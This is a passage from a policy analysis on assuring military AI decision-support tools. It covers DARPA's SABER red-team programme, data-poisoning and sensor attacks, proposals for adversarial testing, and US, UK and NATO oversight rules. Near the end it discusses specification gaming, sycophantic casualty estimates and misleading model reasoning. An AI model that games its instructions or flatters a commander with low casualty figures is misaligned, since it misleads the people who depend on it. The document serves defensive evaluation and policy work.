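Chinese military writers have long treated an opponent's information system as a main target. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study, *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, draws on Chinese military texts that describe modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, networks, commanders and weapons. According to these texts, a side wins by stopping the opposing system from working, which can be done without destroying most of its forces. The recommended targets include the flow of information, the command and reconnaissance functions that depend on it, and the timing of the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

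These ideas predate most of today's military AI but apply easily to it. A data layer that feeds every application carries much of the information flow that the writers want to disrupt, and false data might serve their purpose better than a cut cable, because the staff would go on trusting the system. Doctrine is evidence of what Chinese officers would like to do, but not of whether they could get into a defended network. Chinese headquarters that adopt similar software will have the same weakness.

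### How SABER tests AI in the field

Most published attacks on AI took place in laboratories. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that laboratory researchers control the data and can look inside the model, so their results may not predict what would happen in a real operation. A printed pattern that fools a classifier in a clear photograph may fail when seen through dust, at an angle or from a moving vehicle. A second sensor may contradict the first. Even if the classifier makes a mistake, the vehicle using it may still reach its destination.

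Laboratory work can also make AI look safer than it is. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers have concentrated too much on the model. An enemy might instead interfere with the surroundings, sensors, data links or stored data. The programme's web page, *SABER*, calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown".

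*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a 24-month program. On the program's red team, contractors develop methods of attack, and a government team that includes military operators carries them out. Other teams lend the systems under test, which could enter service within one to three years.

| Stage | Length | Activity | Main measure |
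|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 months | Plan the experiments | None |
| First exercise | 9 months | Attack a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain | Average speed |
| Second exercise | 9 months | Attack a drone on reconnaissance or strike missions | Share of missions completed |
| Wrap-up | 2 months | Record methods and lessons | None |

Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The first sets a baseline, and the team improves its methods between experiments. The red team also gets different amounts of information about its target, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This is one of the best features of the design because it can show how much the attacks depend on that information.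 The attackers who beat KataGo could run a copy of it as often as they liked, and it is hard to know how much worse a real enemy would do without one. If SABER's attacks work only with full knowledge, secrecy is providing most of the protection.

The programme scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the normalised time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The score R rises when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less. DARPA wants R to be 40 per cent above the baseline by the fourth experiment.

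Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so that P is 0.5. If T and C are both 0.6, R is about 1.76. If the team later achieves the same slowdown with T and C at 0.3, R rises to 2.73, an increase of 55 per cent. The team then beats its goal without slowing the vehicle any further. R is a reasonable measure of a red team, since an enemy is more likely to use a cheap attack, but a commander deciding whether to rely on the vehicle needs to see P separately.

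In the drone version of the formula, Bastian's slides measure normal performance by the drone's success rate but performance under attack by its failure rate. If the formula is used as written, a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the red team's score. Presumably the team will use the success rate in both cases.

SABER has published no results, and it started later than planning documents from early 2025 might suggest. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The exercises require a secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the most useful findings may stay classified.

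### What an equivalent test of planning software would need

SABER will not fill the gap for command systems because it covers AI that recognises and classifies things, and excludes language models and cyber attacks on command posts. DARPA will test whether poisoned data can get through a development pipeline, which is relevant to planning software too. The red team will share what it learns, but improving the defences is outside the programme.

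Testers can also detect a slower vehicle more easily than a worse plan. A plan's flaws can stay hidden for days, and even a good plan can fail through bad luck, so testers would need many runs. If an attack cut the success rate of plans from 70 to 50 per cent, testers would need about 93 runs with the attack and 93 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No army can repeat a division-sized exercise 186 times, so most of the runs would have to be simulations, with a few field exercises to check that the simulation is realistic.

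The test would need a real staff as well as the software, because officers might catch the software's mistakes or trust it too much. It would also need a second staff that plans by hand against the same red team. The invented figures below, which give the share of supplies that reaches the front, show why.

| | Before the red team studies the plans | After the red team studies the plans |
|---|---|---|
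| Staff with software | 80% | 50% |
| Staff without software | 70% | 62% |

A test that used only the first column would favour the software. Against an enemy who has had time to learn, the staff in this example would do better without the software, or they could use it for a first draft and vary the result.

SABER's levels of access would also suit tests of a planner. One red team could have a copy of the planner, another could have a set of its old plans, and a third could have only what an enemy could observe of troop movements. If the second team did nearly as well as the first, the headquarters would know that it has to guard its old plans as closely as the software. After the developers fixed a weakness, each team would have to look for a new one, as KataGo's attackers did.

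The army could try a small version at its next large NGC2 exercise, which already has a division, a working data layer and an opposing force. The organisers could give the opposing commander the division's plans from an earlier exercise. They could also extend the planted-error test for targeting staffs to the whole data layer, by planting false but harmless records and counting how many reach an order.

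## Rules for approving and supervising decision-support systems

US policy requires tests against an enemy who adapts, but only for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires evidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that officials have neglected such software because they assume that the person who gives final approval still exercises independent judgement.

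### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive's text supports their reading. Its exclusions include unarmed platforms, cyberspace tools and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This directive requires realistic tests for a missile of this kind, but not for the program that put the target at the top of the operator's list.

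Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. If the Pentagon simply added planning software to that category, the software would have to pass tests but would not need senior approval either.

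The directive requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase, and US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials often cite a rule requiring a "human in the loop" that US policy does not contain. A Pentagon official cited the directive this way in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, June 2026). Even if US policy did contain such a rule, it would guarantee only that a person had approved each strike, as a person did before the Minab school strike.

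On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days but allowed officials to classify them, so the military may have stricter rules than outsiders can see.

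The Pentagon has changed its targeting doctrine but has not published the new version. That version, approved in April, describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

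The Senate's draft of the next defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. That would close part of the gap, but the bill uses the directive's phrase without explaining it. A commander who read a plan for 30 seconds and one who spent an hour looking for its weaknesses could both claim to have complied.

### The rules that do apply

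The most important existing rule is section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The section sets deadlines, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces its text.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team from across the department, led by its chief digital and AI officer |
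| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in particular areas of work |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a common framework for assessing AI models |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system with the framework |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, after naming a successor |

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the team, though it may have set the team up quietly and briefed Congress. The framework must contain performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and intervals for repeating the validation. The section does not explicitly require a test against an opponent who has studied the system, but the team could add one.

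A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and be tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, should qualify. A specialised planning tool used only by the nine people in a division's plans cell would not, even if the division's whole attack depended on it. For planning software, a threshold based on the decisions a tool affects would make more sense than one based on the number of users.

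Two other sections deal with where the software comes from. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that Section 1513 orders a security framework covering data poisoning and tampering, which the Pentagon must write into its contracts. Section 1532 bans AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The ban reduces the risk that a hostile government has tampered with a model, but it does not help if an American company has trained its model on poisoned web pages.

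Until the framework is ready, developers have a non-binding 2021 memo with six tenets of responsible AI, including verification and monitoring in real time. The GAO, Congress's audit office, asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how they applied the memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so these fractions may not hold for the other projects.

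The offices that should check these systems are understaffed. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. The responsible AI working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors that it should fix both problems.

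The office that oversees operational testing reportedly lost about half its staff in 2025. The office matters because it is independent of the programmes whose tests it reviews. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes another GAO audit, which found that the department's testing policies set out no specific processes for applying leading practices. Buyers cannot easily make up for these weaknesses with their own expertise. The GAO found in April 2026 that federal agencies, including the Pentagon, struggle to find specialists who can judge AI vendors' proposals.

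### The case for speed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a memo of 9 January 2026. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, lists the strategy's main demands, including seven "pace-setting" projects, wider access to data and a "model parity" requirement meant to give the military new commercial models within 30 days of release. The strategy also promises to remove bureaucratic "blockers". In a speech that January, Hegseth argued that committees take months or years, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

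There are good reasons to field decision-support systems early and improve them in use. A headquarters that waits for better software keeps planning by hand, which also produces mistakes, and a language model that takes a year to approve is obsolete when it arrives. Ukraine's Delta system improved largely because soldiers used it. Some faults also appear only in use. For example, operators of an early Maven model noticed that it performed poorly in changing weather.

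Soldiers can report only the faults they notice, and rapid adoption puts the same model into many headquarters before anyone has had time to attack it. Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons worried in a letter of 21 September that agencies had put rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. More rules would not necessarily help. Toh (2025) warns in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that criteria such as "efficacy" and "safety" could turn into box-checking unless agencies translate them into concrete specifications. He was writing about the intelligence agencies, but the same risk applies to section 1533.

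The monthly deadline can also be too short for a full evaluation. If an evaluation takes six weeks and a new model arrives every four, testers will always be working on a model that staff are about to replace, so the military must either skip some models or test faster.

The Pentagon has looked for faster ways to test AI models. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a March request for a standard system that could test any vendor's model. It would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, simulate a failing network, and launch automated attacks on the model. It could repeat thousands of scenarios overnight whenever a model changed.

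Automated attacks from a fixed library would still miss new tricks. Finding those would take a more thorough search, perhaps on the scale of the stronger attack on KataGo, which would take about nine days to train on 250 processors if the work divides evenly. A military planning system might be harder or easier to attack, but a search on that scale would fit into a month. A shortage of independent testers may be a more serious obstacle than a lack of time.

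### Britain and NATO

Britain's 2024 policy JSP 936, *Dependable AI*, applies to AI-enabled systems in general, so it covers planning tools as well as weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes it as the ministry's main framework for adopting AI safely. Each part of the ministry has named a senior officer who must be able to show that their organisation has considered the ministry's ethical principles for its AI and has a way to escalate problems.

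This scope is better than that of the US directive. The weakness is that the senior officer belongs to the organisation that wants to use the tool. The ministry's report, which it calls the start of a journey, is evidence that Britain has assigned responsibilities, but not that any planning tool has withstood an attack.

In 2021, NATO agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability, but member states remain responsible for how their own forces use it. NATO's approval of its own version of Maven did not cover the quality of the system's advice.

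Coalitions add a further difficulty because partners' policies on human control can differ. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, identifies three different formulations of such policy among Australia's partners. It also offers five draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine is available. In a combined headquarters, an American officer might approve a target list that British and Australian colleagues would have to examine under different rules. The partners could avoid some of these differences by agreeing before an operation on the strictest check that any of them requires.

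### Precautions and legal review

The laws of war apply to an attack whether or not software helped to plan it. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its duties as binding on all states.

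These duties fall on people, so a commander cannot fulfill them by citing a system's recommendation. AI may make the duties more demanding. If software can compare old and new images of a site in a few minutes, a commander will find it harder to argue that checking a ten-year-old record was not feasible.

Lawyers usually judge a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a report from the Centre for Military Studies at the University of Copenhagen, examines how this standard applies to decision-support systems. A tool's test record should matter a great deal under it, because a commander who knows that the tool's casualty estimates were within 20 per cent of the truth in 300 comparable cases has a much better defence than one who knows only that headquarters approved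 it.

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". It is unclear whether this covers planning software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory. One objection is that maps and spreadsheets also affect who gets attacked, yet they do not undergo legal review. A workable rule would be to review software whose output can enter an attack order without a person redoing the analysis. That would include a program that ranks targets but not one that formats a briefing. A single review before purchase would not be enough if the supplier replaces the model every month.

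### An assurance case for a convoy planner

An assurance case, which states its conditions and evidence, would be more useful to a commander than a certificate. The table outlines one for a hypothetical program that chooses routes and departure times for a division's ammunition convoys.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Against an enemy who has studied its past routes, staff with the tool get convoys through on time at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below that of staff planning by hand |
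| Conditions of use | Trucks only; one named software version; road reports less than 12 hours old; an officer free to change the route |
| Evidence | 200 separate simulated runs with the tool and 200 without, against a red team that holds a month of old plans; two field exercises to check the simulation |
| Known ways to defeat it | A drone watching the depot gate; false road reports; a stolen account; a bridge that every route uses |
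| Monitoring | Failures among the last 20 convoys; age of the road reports; share of plans that officers change |
| Withdrawal | Eight failures in 20 convoys, an unapproved change to the software, or 12 hours without fresh road reports |

Suppose that 164 of the 200 convoys get through with the tool (82 per cent) and 150 without it (75 per cent). The difference is 7 percentage points in the tool's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 point worse to 15 points better. The tests therefore support the claim in the table but do not establish that the tool improves deliveries. A commander might reasonably accept a tool that could be slightly worse if it saves the staff several hours a day, but could not weigh that trade-off if the supplier reported only the 82 per cent.

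Each known way to defeat the tool needs its own test or an added condition on the tool's use. If the success rate drops to 60 per cent when the red team can watch the depot gate, the case should include a condition that staff not use the tool when enemy drones can see the gate. Software may not be able to fix the problem with the bridge, in which case engineers would have to build a second crossing or the commander would have to accept the risk knowingly.

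The withdrawal rule balances the risk of false alarms against the delay in detecting a real problem. If the tool still works as it did in the tests, the chance of eight or more failures in a given set of 20 convoys is about 2 per cent. If the enemy has worked out the tool's patterns and half the convoys now fail, the chance is about 87 per cent. But a division that sends five convoys a day would need four days to collect 20 results, and about ten convoys would fail in that time. Staff who want an earlier warning could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

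Someone outside the operations staff should be able to suspend the tool, because officers in a hurry have overridden warnings before. The staff also need practice in planning convoys by hand. A suspended tool should return to use only after a new red team has tested it.

An assurance case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, which is similar to an assurance case, was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. To guard against this, the Pentagon could pay a second team to argue that the tool is unfit, and give both arguments to the commanders who use it.

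### Which failures the proposals would catch

Rosen and Anderson-Samways combine several safeguards that other analysts also favour. The table compares four common proposals. Operator certification is stricter than the training that Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend, because an operator can fail it.

| Proposal | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A named officer accountable for each engagement | Warnings that staff override in haste | A false record that looks current |
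| Complete logs | An intruder's changes; faults that recur | The first bad strike or plan |
| Adversarial testing before purchase | Habits that an enemy could exploit | Old records in the real database; faults in later versions |
| Operator certification | Plans that ignore obvious limits; use outside the tested conditions | Errors that look right even to an expert |

Naming an accountable officer is easy, but the effect depends on what happens after a mistake. The military presumably could find out who approved the flagged records before the Minab strike, but nine months later it has named nobody. An officer who expects an investigation to end without anyone being named has less reason to slow down.

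Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, four half-hour reviews per target would take 680 hours a day, or 85 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find 85 people, but that is more than four times the 20 who supposedly replaced a targeting cell of 2,000. If the military wants both careful review and very small staffs, it will have to strike fewer targets.

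Logs are useful mostly after an incident, when investigators need to trace an intruder or a fatal mistake. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. That reasoning is worth keeping, but it can be misleading, so investigators should treat it as a lead to check against the data.

Adversarial testing is the only one of the four that looks for weaknesses an enemy has not yet used. It can also find faults that no enemy caused. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about "specification gaming", in which a model follows its instructions literally without serving their purpose, for example by favouring minor targets because they are easy to confirm. They also worry about sycophancy, such as a low casualty estimate for a strike that the commander evidently wants. A tester could check for sycophancy by submitting the same strike twice,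 mentioning the commander's enthusiasm in only one brief, and comparing the estimates.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes testing models before deployment, setting safety thresholds for purchases, and retesting models throughout their lives. The later tests matter as much as the first because suppliers keep replacing their models.

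Operators could earn certification by passing a test with planted errors, like the one for targeting staffs. A lecture alone would not be enough, and might only make officers overconfident in the software. Certificates should lapse when the model changes substantially, because an officer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may miss those of another.

If the Pentagon could adopt only one of these proposals for planning tools, adversarial testing would probably be the best choice, because existing rules for these tools do the least to address an enemy who adapts. For targeting software, expiry dates on records would be a more direct safeguard, since adversarial testing would not have corrected the old record behind the Minab strike.

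### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also restrict how customers use their models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth's January strategy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop the limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

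The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency uses another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, and that the memorandum allows for a waiver in that case. The government apparently found this model hard to give up, even though it wanted to punish the company.

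The government has a strong argument that it should decide, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a commander can't base a plan on a tool that its supplier might switch off during a battle. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and the supplier's limits matter more while the public rules are vague or out of date. Neither side's position would do much to make planning software more reliable. Anthropic's two limits did not cover such software, and US forces used Claude within Maven to help plan strikes on Iran during the dispute.

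Usage limits are also hard for a company to enforce on classified networks, where it may see little of what its customer does. Such limits can rule out a category of use, but they don't show whether a permitted use works. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons would not stop a model from proposing the same predictable supply route every night.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make planning tools more dependable, because an unannounced update can undo months of testing. The AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes Heidy Khlaaf on xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced antisemitic posts after the company changed its standing instructions. Under the new clause, a military user should at least hear about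 such a change in time to repeat the tests.

The clause does not require a supplier to report flaws that it discovers in its own model. The Pentagon can set deadlines for suppliers to respond to problems with their models. Its contract guidance from October 2026 gives them 15 business days to respond to a written notice about output that breaches the administration's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. That is three weeks, more than half the length of the 38-day campaign against Iran. For a flaw that an enemy could exploit, a contract could require the supplier to warn the military within a day and let an officer who knows what the staff would use instead decide whether to suspend the tool.
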